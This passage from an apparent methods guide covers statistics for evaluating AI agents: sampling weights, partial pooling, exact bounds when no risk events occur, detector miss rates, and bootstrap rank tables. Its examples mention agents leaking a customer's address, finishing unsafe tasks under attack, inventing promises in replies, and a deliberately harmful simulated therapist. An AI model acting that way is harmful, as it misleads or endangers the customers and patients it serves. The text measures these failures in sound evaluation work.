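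Unequal sampling can also be deliberate. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between real users and a chatbot for emotional support. They wanted enough examples of good, mixed and poor performance, so they drew 333 conversations from each group. Conversations in which the chatbot performed well made up a third of this sample but only 3.6 percent of the 18,383 conversations it came from.

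To describe all 18,383 conversations, an analyst has to weight each sampled one by the number it represents, about 2 for a good conversation, 47 for a mixed one and 7 for a poor one. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone reporting a mean across the groups to say whether it uses these weights. Weighting also reduces precision. If scores vary equally within the three groups, the weighted average of the 999 conversations is about as precise as an average of 458 sampled in the original proportions.

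### Why the smallest cells look best and worst

Evaluators often list the scenarios in which an agent did best and worst. When cells differ in size, small ones tend to fill both ends of the list because their averages have larger standard errors. The standard error is *s*/√*n*, a formula that *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces to Abraham de Moivre in 1730. A cell with a tenth as many conversations has a standard error about three times as large, so its average falls far from the true rate more often, in either direction.

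Wainer gives the example of kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, but so are those with the highest, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest.

He found the same pattern in the reading scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected if size had no effect, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. Advocates of small schools cited how often such schools ranked near the top, and donors paid to split up large ones.

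Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70 percent in every scenario, and some cells have five conversations while others have 50. About 17 percent of the small cells will have a perfect score, and about 16 percent will have a score of 40 percent or less. Cells with 50 conversations will almost never have scores that extreme. All the differences between cells are due to chance, so a list of cell scores would not show the agent's strengths and weaknesses.

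The AGENTS4D results contain a likely example. Zhou and colleagues compared attacks that had the same task, method and intended harm but reached the agent by different routes. Among the ten pairs of routes they could compare, the two largest differences in the unsafe rate, 80 and 50 points, each came from a single task, so their bootstrap intervals have zero width. They mark such intervals as descriptive only.

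The companion data show why a rate needs its count beside it. Of 31,197 rated conversations, 712 (2.28 percent) were rated good. The share was lowest in conversations about gender scripts (0 of 28) and acute crises (1 of 868). In three low-risk scenarios, it was between 10.7 and 15.7 percent.

Gender scripts rank last by percentage, but zero good conversations out of 28 is compatible with any true rate from zero to almost that of the low-risk group. If the true rate were 10 percent, 28 conversations would include no good one about 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁸ = 0.052), and at the overall rate of 2.28 percent this would happen more than half the time. The next section gives exact bounds for such counts. At the overall rate, acute crises would have produced about 20 good conversations, so the single one observed is strong evidence that the companion did worse there.

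Liu and colleagues also report that 19 of the 27 cells below their minimum sample size (70 percent) contained no good conversation. Small cells would produce this result even without a widespread failure. If each held 15 conversations and the true rate of good conversations were 2.28 percent, about 71 percent of the cells would contain none.

### Partial pooling

A cell's own mean is noisy, and the mean of all cells ignores whatever is special about the cell. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each cell by a weighted average of the two:

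estimate = *w* × cell mean + (1 − *w*) × overall mean, with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

Here *σ*² is the variance of single scores within a cell, *n* is the number of conversations in the cell, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true means across cells. The formula comes from weighting the cell's own mean and the overall mean by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The cell's mean has variance *σ*²/*n*. The overall mean, as an estimate of the cell's true mean, is typically off by *τ*, so its variance is *τ*². Wainer describes an older form of the idea, Kelley's equation, in which the best estimate of a true value is the observed value moved towards its group's average.

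For pass-or-fail marks with a success rate around 70 percent, *σ*² is about 0.2. With *n* = 5 and *τ* = 0.1, the variance of the cell mean is 0.2/5 = 0.04, and *w* = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. Agent A's score of 100 percent in scenario 2 moves most of the way towards the agent's average of 80 percent, to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84 percent. Its score of 60 percent in scenario 3 becomes 76 percent.

The expected errors support such a large correction. If *τ* is 0.1 and the agent's overall mean is well known, a cell mean from five conversations is typically off by 20 points, the overall mean by 10 and the partially pooled estimate by 9. The overall mean is therefore a better estimate of a cell than the mean of five conversations from that cell. The cell's own mean gets half the weight once *n* reaches *σ*²/*τ*², which is 20 conversations here.

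Weighting can change the order of cells only when their sizes differ, because cells of the same size have the same *w*. Suppose the overall mean is 70 percent, one cell has 5 successes in 5 runs, and another has 54 in 60. Their raw rates are 100 and 90 percent. The small cell has a weight of 0.2 and an estimate of 76 percent, while the large one has a weight of 0.75 and an estimate of 85 percent, so the large cell now ranks higher.

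The analyst also has to decide which mean the cells move towards. Moving each of A's and B's cells towards that agent's own average leaves A's lead at 10 points. Moving them all towards one common average cuts the lead to 2 points, and in effect assumes that agents differ no more than scenarios do. A fuller model avoids this assumption by giving each agent and each scenario its own effect and pooling only what remains, which is how unusually well or badly an agent does in a particular scenario.

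### Two objections to partial pooling

Partial pooling can hide a cell where the agent is truly bad. Suppose an agent that averages 80 percent success fails all five conversations in one scenario. If that scenario's own result gets a weight of 0.2, the pooled estimate is 64 percent, which looks like a mild weakness. But an agent with a true success rate of 64 percent would fail all five conversations only about 0.6 percent of the time.

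The failure comes from assuming that true cell means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes a rate near zero almost impossible before any data are seen. A distribution with heavier tails still pulls the estimates for ordinary cells toward the overall mean but leaves those for extreme cells closer to their own data. More conversations also help. After 50 failures in 50 conversations, the weight on the cell's own data would be 0.71 and the estimate would be 23 percent. But the objection is right when the goal is to find broken scenarios. For that purpose, an evaluator should look at the raw counts and rerun any cell with five failures in five, whatever the pooled estimate.

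The other objection is that the estimates depend on *τ*, which a small evaluation can hardly measure. The table shows how *τ* affects A's perfect score in scenario 2.

| Assumed spread between scenarios (*τ*) | Weight on the cell's own mean | Estimate for A in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 94% |

An analyst can estimate *τ*² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance between the observed cell means. For A, the observed variance is 0.027 and chance alone would produce about 0.035. The difference is negative, so the usual rule sets *τ* to zero and estimates every scenario at 80 percent. But four cells of five conversations each are too few to show that A does equally well in every scenario, and a true *τ* of 0.1 or even 0.2 could easily have produced the same data.

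A Bayesian model handles this better by giving *τ* a prior and averaging over the plausible values. The prior matters a great deal in small cells. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions, the mean of a cell with *n* conversations has a weight of *n*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* acts like a number of imaginary conversations at the overall rate. Their prior for *d* has a mean of 1, which would give the mean of a five-conversation cell a weight of 83 percent.

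HiBayES, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In one example, its prior puts about 95 percent of the probability on a spread below 0.2 on this scale. Even at 0.2, a cell of five conversations with a success rate of 70 percent would get a weight of only about 4 percent. Both models would adjust the spread to the data, but a handful of small cells would provide little information about it, so the two analyses could disagree widely about the same cell.

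In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) answer the objection that priors are subjective by pointing out that the analyst states them openly, so others can criticise them. They recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to check whether it implies believable scores. Openness is a good reply if the report also shows how the result changes under other reasonable priors, because stating a prior doesn't show whether it determined the result.

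### Hierarchical models built for AI evaluation

A hierarchical model estimates the cells and the spread between them together. Luettgau and colleagues designed theirs for evaluations with nested groups and, in some cases, fewer than 20 data points each. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47 percent of 1,257 coding items and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all items gives about 78 percent because most of them are reasoning items, whereas the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

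An evaluator could get much the same estimate by averaging the two domain rates, which gives 65.5 percent. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the simpler method gives an unreliable standard error. That criticism is too harsh for a claim about these two domains, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. It does apply to claims about domains in general. The model's much wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in those claims, though its width must depend heavily on the prior because there are only two domains.

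They treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe in small evaluations. Under this rule, A and B would count as equivalent in scenario 3 of the running example, even though the interval for their difference runs from −60 to +60 points.

Keller and colleagues tested a related approach, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of performance on the wider population of similar questions were close to the simple averages, and its intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check.

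The model also separates variation between questions (*τ*² above) from inconsistency on the same question (*σ*²). NIST reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. Despite the similar averages, results on the table task were more consistent when a model repeated a question and varied more from one question to another. Partial pooling would therefore move the estimates for the table questions less toward their mean.

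*LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on a version of Gemini for tutoring, also used hierarchical regressions to evaluate whole conversations, because each participant had played a learner with each system several times. Arawjo agrees that Bayesian inference is more principled in small studies, but his package uses frequentist methods, and he leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

With 60 conversations in 12 equal cells, a hierarchical model adds little to the ranking because the order of A, B and C is the same in every scenario. It is more useful when cells differ in size, when there are a dozen or more scenarios to estimate the spread from, or when someone wants to act on a single scenario's result.

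### One score for quality and risk

A composite score is also a weighted average. It combines different measures, such as success and safety, into one number, and the weights determine how much success makes up for a given amount of harm.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator subtracts *λ* times the risk event rate from the success rate. B scores 0.70 − 0.20*λ* and C scores 0.55 − 0.05*λ*. If *λ* is 1, so that revealing a customer's address counts the same as one failed task, both score 0.50. B ranks higher for any smaller *λ* and C for any larger one. The conversations can't determine *λ*, because it expresses how bad the developer considers a leak. A bootstrap of the composite score keeps *λ* fixed, so its interval doesn't reflect disagreement about what *λ* should be.

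An agent can also have a high mean despite a severe failure. If it scores 9.5 out of 10 in 19 conversations and 0 in one where it leaks an address, its mean is 9.03. An agent that scores 9 in all 20 has a mean of 9.00 and ranks lower, even though the conversation with the leak received a zero, the harshest penalty the scale allows.

Zhou and colleagues ranked their 20 pairings by adding each one's rank for safety to its rank for task completion. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fourth, although its conditional unsafe rate was 82.74 percent. OpenClaw with Qwen3.7-Plus, the safest pairing at 58.02 percent, came fifth. The DeepSeek pairing ranked 13th for safety and tied for third for completion, for a total of 16.5. The Qwen pairing ranked first for safety and 16th for completion, for a total of 17. Adding ranks discards the size of the gaps, so a 7-point lead in completion outweighed a 25-point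 deficit in safety.

The ranking was only descriptive. Zhou and colleagues also identified the five pairings, including the safest one, that no other pairing matched or beat on both measures. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro wasn't among them because Hermes with GPT-5.5 had the same completion rate and a conditional unsafe rate 12 points lower.

Task completion was a poor guide to safety throughout the study. Agents finished the task in 4,344 of 4,461 unsafe runs (97 percent), compared with 91 percent of safe runs. Any composite score that rewards completion therefore gives most unsafe runs full marks for completion.

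Developers can avoid the exchange rate by setting a maximum acceptable risk, then ranking the agents within that limit by success. With a 10 percent limit on observed rates, B would drop out and A would rank above C. However, A's 0 of 20 and C's 1 of 20 are small counts, so they don't establish that the true rates are below the limit.

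## Cells with few or no risk events

Agent A had no risk events in its 20 conversations, B had four and C had one. The developer wants to know how high A's true risk could be and whether A is safer than B. The ordinary bootstrap can't be used to answer the first question, and it overstates the certainty of the answer to the second.

### Why resampling zeros gives zero

None of A's 20 conversations had a risk event, so every resample has a risk rate of zero. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are therefore both zero, no matter how many resamples we take, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.

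The data don't support that much certainty. An agent that causes a risk event in 5 percent of its conversations has a 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent chance of causing none in 20 conversations, in which case it would look as safe as A.

This mistake can also make a study look large enough when it isn't. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tested five AI therapists and a self-help booklet on simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. Each therapist had 30 pairings with patients. To check whether 30 was enough, the team resampled between one and 30 pairings and tracked the width of the 95 percent interval. They considered a measure settled once its interval had almost stopped narrowing or its data showed no variation. Some measures of rare harms had no events, and these typically counted as settled after a single pairing.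 But one pairing without an event is compatible with almost any risk rate, and even 30 are compatible with a true rate as high as 9.5 percent.

A zero-width interval can also appear away from zero. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, tested simple programs on tasks with eight operations, some of which had to come before others. In one group of tasks, four particular operations had to come before the other four. A program that chose the order at random had a (4! × 4!)/8! = 1/70, or 1.43 percent, chance of success on each attempt. It failed all 256 independent attempts, which had a probability of about 2.5 percent.

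The researchers then averaged the program's results over four levels of difficulty. It always succeeded at the easiest level and never at the other three, so every resample averaged exactly 25 percent. The resulting interval had zero width and missed the true average of 25.37 percent. The rare event here was a success, not a harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Anand and colleagues recognised the problem and added Wilson intervals, which put the true success rate on the tasks where the program never succeeded at no more than 1.48 percent.

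### The exact upper bound

A better approach is to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced the zeros. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing a risk event, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises. The exact upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which it reaches 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

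The bound is 13.9 percent for A's 20 conversations and 45 percent for any one of A's cells, each of which has no events in five conversations.

The rule of three approximates the same calculation. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Conversations without a risk event | Rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance of this result if the true risk is 5% |
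|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 0.6% |

The shortcut works well from about 30 conversations, but it is much too high for single cells and applies only when there are no events. With one or more events, the exact upper bound is the event rate at which a count that low or lower has a 5 percent chance. That bound is 21.6 percent for C, which had one event in 20, and 40.1 percent for B, which had four in 20.

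The bound also depends on whether it is a one-sided limit or part of a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula and A's upper limit rises to 16.8 percent. The shortcut becomes 3.7/*n*.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how well language models judge the work of a customer support agent, using 100 correct runs and 300 runs each with one deliberately inserted fault. Most of the study's intervals come from a percentile bootstrap, but Mohammadi used two-sided exact intervals for the main detection and false alarm rates whenever the observed rate was 0 or 100 percent. One judge, which checked every step, raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, and the exact interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6 percent.

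If 5 percent of real runs contained a fault, every flagged run would be faulty at the observed false alarm rate of zero, but only 55 percent would be if the false alarm rate were at the 3.6 percent limit.

Some zero-width intervals remain elsewhere in the study. For example, the same judge flagged the faulty run and passed its correct original in all 151 pairs, which gave a bootstrap interval from 100 to 100 percent. If the pairs were independent, an exact interval would start at about 98 percent. A zero-width interval can be right when the result doesn't depend on chance. Mohammadi's rule-based checker always catches one type of fault and never catches another, so its detection rate on an equal mix of the two is exactly 50 percent in any repeat.

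Exact bounds can still miss the true value. The 256 failed attempts by Anand and colleagues' program give a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 1.16 percent, which is below the true rate of 1.43 percent. At that true rate, 256 failures in a row have a probability of 2.5 percent, so this miss is among the up to 5 percent of studies in which a 95 percent bound may fail.

### Wilson and Bayesian bounds

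The Wilson interval from the earlier section on small cells puts A's risk between 0 and 16.1 percent, close to the exact two-sided limit of 16.8 percent. The one-sided Wilson bound is 11.9 percent, which is slightly too low compared with the exact bound of 13.9 percent. For example, if the true risk were 13 percent, 6 percent of evaluations would have no events, and their Wilson bound would be below the true rate.

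A Bayesian bound depends on the prior, most of all when there are no events. A uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), or 13.3 percent for A. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent. An analyst can also use a prior that has the same effect as adding earlier conversations with similar agents to the data.

| Prior for A's risk | Expected risk after 0 of 20 | 95% upper bound |
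|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Like 20 earlier conversations with one risk event | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Like 40 earlier conversations with five risk events | 8.3% | 14.9% |

Both default priors are supposed to be neutral, but A's expected risk is almost twice as high under one as under the other. For B, which had four events, the two values are much closer, at 22.7 and 21.4 percent.

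Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use what they know about such events. A uniform prior gives even odds that the risk is above 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe about an agent close to release. Some analysts defend this prior as cautious because it tends to overstate small risks. Winkler and colleagues contrast such caution with candor, which means stating a realistic prior and accepting the result.

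Their argument is convincing when relevant earlier data exist, but developers may disagree about which data are relevant. The last row of the table uses as many conversations and risk events as B and C had together and gives a higher bound than the uniform prior. A developer who considers A a new and safer design might prefer the third row, which halves the bound. A report should therefore give the exact bound alongside any bound from an informative prior, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the 20 conversations.

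### Repairing the bootstrap with imaginary conversations

Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap, described earlier for success rates, also works for zero counts. Adding one imaginary risk event and one imaginary safe conversation to A's 20 conversations gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 13.6 percent. This is somewhat narrower than the exact two-sided interval but much better than an interval of zero width.

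Anglin tested several interval methods on simulated samples of 10 to 250 observations, with true success rates from 50 to 95 percent and 2,000 resamples per interval. At a 95 percent success rate, which is equivalent to a 5 percent risk rate, the ordinary percentile interval contained the true value in 38 percent of samples of 10 and 66 percent of samples of 20. The textbook interval did about as badly, with 40 and 66 percent.

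Samples with no failures account for almost all of this shortfall. They make up 60 percent of samples of 10 and 36 percent of samples of 20, and each one produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. In most of the percentile interval's errors, the whole interval lay above the true success rate. For risk events, this would mean reporting too little risk.

The bias-corrected BCa bootstrap did better but still had problems with fewer than 50 observations at an event rate of 10 percent, and with fewer than 75 at 5 percent. The pseudo-count version had acceptable coverage at every sample size and event rate that Anglin tested, and narrower intervals than BCa.

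Adding more imaginary data (two successes and two failures) made the results worse, because the interval sometimes moved so far towards 50 percent that it no longer included the true rate. Anglin reports coverage as low as 25 percent, but this may be a misprint, because a direct calculation gives a minimum near 80 percent.

The study simulated no events with a rate below 5 percent, so it doesn't show how the method performs for an event that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. With only 20 conversations, the interval would probably contain such a rate but be far too wide to distinguish it from 10 percent.

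Anglin simulated texts grouped by writer, where each writer corresponds to a scenario. The true success rate was 90 percent, the correlation between texts by the same writer was about 0.1, and each sample contained between five and 50 writers. With about 30 texts per writer, an interval that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65 percent of the time. The pseudo-count repair alone didn't solve this. Even with three texts per writer, a bootstrap that added imaginary texts but redrew texts individually averaged about 92 percent coverage.

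To keep the groups intact, Anglin added one imaginary person with one success and one failure. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling people with all their texts gave 91.7 percent coverage, and resampling people and then their texts gave 94.7 percent. A formula-based interval with the two adjustments described earlier also reached 94.7 percent.

The running example has only four scenarios, fewer than the smallest number of people that Anglin tested. An added imaginary scenario would be one of only five, so the result would depend heavily on it.

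The ordinary bootstrap is still unreliable when a cell has only one event. C had one event in 20 runs, which gives a percentile interval of 0 to 15 percent, while the exact two-sided interval is 0.1 to 25 percent.

### Is A safer than B?

Resampling conversations within the four fixed scenarios always gives A a risk of zero. B has no events in 0.8²⁰ = 1.2 percent of resamples, so A is safer in 98.8 percent and tied with B in the rest. The 95 percent interval for the difference in risk runs from 5 to 40 percentage points. Other methods applied to the same counts give weaker evidence that A is safer.

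| Method | Result for A's 0 of 20 and B's 4 of 20 |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap within cells | A safer in 98.8% of resamples; B's risk 5 to 40 points higher |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | A safer in about 95%, ties in 3%; interval starts at 0 |
| Hybrid score interval | B's risk −0.05 to +42 points higher |
| Fisher's exact test | Two-sided p = 0.106 |
| Posterior with uniform priors | 97.6% probability that A is safer |

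The bootstrap gives the strongest result because it treats A's risk as known to be zero, so all the uncertainty in the difference comes from B. Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval allows for A's risk being as high as 16.1 percent, and its lower end just crosses zero. The pseudo-count bootstrap, with its two extra conversations for each agent, does almost the same.

Fisher's exact test takes the total of four risk events as given and asks how they would be divided if the agents were equally risky. The chance that all four would belong to B is

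(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) = 0.053.

An equally extreme result in B's favour has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.106. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce with four events in total, so the test needs at least five events to reach the 0.05 level, however much riskier B is than A. If B had one more event, the p-value would be 0.047.

The posterior probability looks stronger partly because it doesn't have this limitation. A's risk has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 21, and B's has parameters 5 and 17. The probability that A is the riskier agent is then

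(17 × 18 × 19 × 20 × 21)/(38 × 39 × 40 × 41 × 42) = 0.024.

The mid-p-value, a common adjustment to Fisher's test, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives a one-sided value of 0.027, close to the posterior's 0.024, so most of the difference between Fisher's test and the posterior comes from the small number of possible results.

The comparison is also less sensitive to the prior than A's upper bound. If each agent's prior is equivalent to 20 earlier conversations with one risk event, the probability that A is safer is almost unchanged at 97.3 percent, while A's upper bound falls from 13.3 to 7.4 percent. A prior that makes similar risks for the two agents more likely would lower the probability more, for the reasons given earlier for success rates.

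The bootstrap fails differently when the claim is about other scenarios. B had one event in each scenario and A had none, so all four scenario differences are 20 points. Every redraw of whole scenarios gives the same difference, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The t interval on scenario differences also has zero width, because their standard deviation is zero. This even spread is accidental. If B's four events were scattered randomly over its 20 conversations, they would fall one per scenario only 13 percent of the time. The sign-flip test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125, the smallest possible with four scenarios.

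These data are enough to conclude that B has a problem, whether or not A is safer. The exact one-sided lower bound for B's risk is 7.1 percent, and leaking a customer's address that often would be unacceptable for most products. A is probably safer than B, but the evidence is not conclusive. The evaluation also doesn't show that A is safe, because A's risk could be as high as 13.9 percent. A developer could reasonably reject B and run more tests before releasing A.

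A had zero events and C had one, so the counts are very weak evidence about which is safer. C is never safer than A in the bootstrap resamples, but the p-value from Fisher's exact test is 1 and the posterior probability that A is safer is only 76 percent.

Published comparisons of rare harms often rest on counts this small. In 30 pairings per therapist, Steenstra and colleagues recorded four simulated suicides with a popular therapist persona on the platform Character.AI and one with Google's Gemini. They found no significant difference between therapists but suggested that the raw totals raised questions about safety. Fisher's test gives p = 0.35 for four events against one. One event in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14.9 percent, above the 13.3 percent observed with Character.AI. These totals justify more simulations but are too small to support a safety ranking.

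### Combining zeros from several cells

Suppose an agent has no risk events in ten scenarios with five conversations each. The 50 conversations together give an upper bound of 5.8 percent on its average risk. This bound holds even if the scenarios have different risks, because for any given average, the chance of seeing no events is highest when the risks are equal.

The pooled bound of 5.8 percent applies only to an equal mix of the ten scenarios, and the bound for a single scenario is still 45 percent. If the agent caused harm in 45 percent of conversations in one scenario and never in the other nine, its average risk would be 4.5 percent, within the pooled bound, and it would have a 5 percent chance of showing no events in the evaluation. If half of real customers brought the problem in that one scenario, the risk in use would be 22.5 percent, almost four times the pooled bound.

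Partial pooling would give a lower estimate for each scenario by assuming that the scenarios have similar risks, but data without any events can't show whether that is true.

Pooling a thousand conversations without an event from one scenario bounds the risk in that scenario at 0.3 percent but gives no bound for other scenarios. A's 20 conversations come from four scenarios. If an agent always or never caused harm in a given scenario, the 20 conversations would count as only four observations, and the bound for other scenarios would be 53 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios, the effective sample size is about nine and the bound is 28 percent. The true correlation can't be estimated from A's results because they are all the same.

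Counting repeated data as independent can make a bound badly wrong. Anand and colleagues ran their random-order program under 24 combinations of other settings, with 256 attempts per combination at the tasks with a true success rate of 1.43 percent. None of the 6,144 attempts succeeded. Treating them all as independent would give an upper bound of 0.05 percent, almost 30 times lower than the true rate. The other settings had no effect on this program, and it used the same random orders under every combination, so only 256 attempts were independent, which is the number Anand and colleagues used in their calculation.

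### Risk events that nobody detects

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator notices every risk event. If a detector catches only a share *s* of them, the probability of recording an event in a conversation is *s* × *p*, where *p* is the true risk. When no events are recorded, the usual upper bound therefore applies to *s* × *p*, and dividing it by *s* gives the bound on *p*. If the detector catches half of all events, A's upper bound rises from 13.9 to 28 percent.

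One of the faults inserted in Mohammadi's study was an invented promise at the end of the agent's reply, such as a claim that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The judge that checked every step caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, though it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. At that detection rate of 18 percent, A's 20 conversations would only put an upper bound of 77 percent on the rate of such promises.

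Even 18 percent overstates how well the judge detects invented promises in general. Mohammadi used four different sentences, and the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, all eight times. It caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. If this judge found no promises like those three, that result would provide no useful bound on how often they occur.

A judge's detection rate can also overstate how well it detects faults. A second judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For each type of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, although it had no information about the faults. It flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the correct versions from its detection rate. The second judge's corrected detection rate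 for these faults was zero.

Tests with inserted faults may not predict how well a judge detects an agent's own mistakes. In a later run, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 cases in which Mohammadi had cut the agent's work short. When a language model acted as the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 episodes in which the model had stopped early on its own, and the judge caught six of them. Many of the episodes it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, but none of the episodes with inserted faults did.

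Validating a detector takes many real conversations, because only those that contain a true event can be used to estimate its detection rate. If 10 percent of 30 conversations contain an event, the estimate rests on only three. Anglin simulated this situation for the F1 score and found that with 30 to 100 observations, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90 percent coverage.

Some of B's four events might be false alarms, but someone can check this by reading four conversations. Finding any events the detector missed in A would mean reading all 20.

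### Conversations that end early

An agent also has fewer opportunities to cause or reveal harm if its conversations are short. Steenstra and colleagues found an example with a therapist agent they had deliberately made harmful as a control. They instructed it to show no empathy, evoke shame and tell patients they would never change. All its simulated patients dropped out after the first session.

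To compare the therapists fairly, the researchers used only first sessions. The harmful therapist did worse on several measures, including dropouts and total adverse outcomes, but it had fewer crises in which patients expressed an intention to harm themselves. Character.AI had about 12 times as many of these crises, based on estimates from the statistical model.

Steenstra and colleagues think this happened because patients dropped out before they could express such distress. Dropping out between sessions can't explain a difference within the first session. But patients could also end a session early, and clinicians who reviewed the transcripts thought it realistic for patients to leave a hostile one. Patients may also have confided less in a therapist that insulted them. In either case, the low count doesn't show that the harmful therapist was safer.

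One way to account for conversation length is to calculate the risk per turn. Suppose 20 conversations of ten turns contain no risk event. If the risk is the same in every turn, these 200 turns give an upper bound of 1.5 percent per turn, or 13.9 percent over ten turns. If each conversation had ended after four turns, the 80 turns would give an upper bound of 3.7 percent per turn, or 31 percent over ten turns.

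This calculation fails if the risk grows as a conversation continues. An agent might reveal an address only after a customer has asked several times, and 20 conversations that ended after turn 4 would provide no evidence about the risk at turn 8. The calculation also fails if conversations end because something is going wrong, since the turns that never happened would have been more dangerous than average. Evaluators should report how many conversations reached each length and why the others stopped. If the agent's behaviour made users leave, as the harmful therapist's did, the early ending may count as a risk event.

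## Ranking three or more agents

The win share compares two agents at a time, but developers often want to rank three or more. The only extra bootstrap step is to rank every agent in each resample. The results are harder to interpret than a win share, because a tiny change in an average can move an agent by a whole rank and a long ranking depends on many comparisons at once.

### A table of rank frequencies

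1. Draw a resample for every agent, using the resampling unit that fits the claim.
2. Calculate each agent's average and rank all the agents, putting any that tie in random order.
3. Record the rank of each agent.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often each agent held each rank.

Redrawing conversations within the four fixed scenarios of the running example gives this table.

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Mean rank |
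|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 22% | 2% | 1.26 |
| B | 22% | 63% | 15% | 1.93 |
| C | 2% | 15% | 83% | 2.80 |

A beats C outright in about 95 percent of resamples, B beats C in 80 percent and A beats B in 72 percent. The full order A, B, C appears in only 62 percent, because it requires all three results in the same resample.

Resampling whole scenarios, with the same draw for every agent, never reverses this order, because no weighting of the four scenarios puts a lower-ranked agent ahead. The same accidental agreement among the scenarios inflated A's paired win share to 94 percent.

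### What the summaries leave out

Evaluators with many agents usually condense the table. The mean rank is an agent's average rank over all resamples. It doesn't show how much the rank varies: an agent that always comes second and one that comes first half the time and third half the time both have a mean rank of 2.

The top-1 frequency, the share of resamples in which an agent comes first, depends on which other agents are in the test. If the developer added an exact copy of A, the two would split the first places and neither could come first in more than half of the resamples, even though A would be as good as before.

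*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports both summaries for 11 coding agents, each a combination of an agent program and a language model. It uses 200 cases from three benchmarks to score how well the agents worked along the way, for instance whether they repeated steps for no reason. It then resamples the cases. The top five agents are listed below.

| Agent | Score | Mean rank | First | In the top three |
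|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.742 | 1.42 | 63% | 98% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 0.731 | 2.11 | 22% | 94% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 0.721 | 2.87 | 10% | 81% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5 | 0.715 | 4.26 | 3% | 31% |
| Qoder | 0.714 | 4.39 | 2% | 28% |

He and colleagues conclude that the division between stronger and weaker agents is stable but that several agents in the middle are too close to separate. That is a fair reading, but the figures can't all be exact. Anyone who publishes a rank table can check it quickly by adding up its columns. Without ties, the mean ranks of 11 agents always add up to 66 and the top-three frequencies to 300 percent. In the full table, they add up to 64 and 343 percent. Letting tied agents share the better rank would shift both totals in this direction, but it would also tend to push the total of the top-1 frequencies above 100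 percent, and that total is exactly 100.

A rank correlation compares two complete rankings. Spearman's version is

1 − 6∑*d*²/(*k*(*k*² − 1)),

where *k* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Three agents without ties allow only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. In the running example, the correlation between the observed ranking and the resampled ones averages 0.77. That figure doesn't show where the rankings disagree. Swapping A and B gives 0.5, and so does swapping B and C, but only the first swap changes which agent the developer would release.

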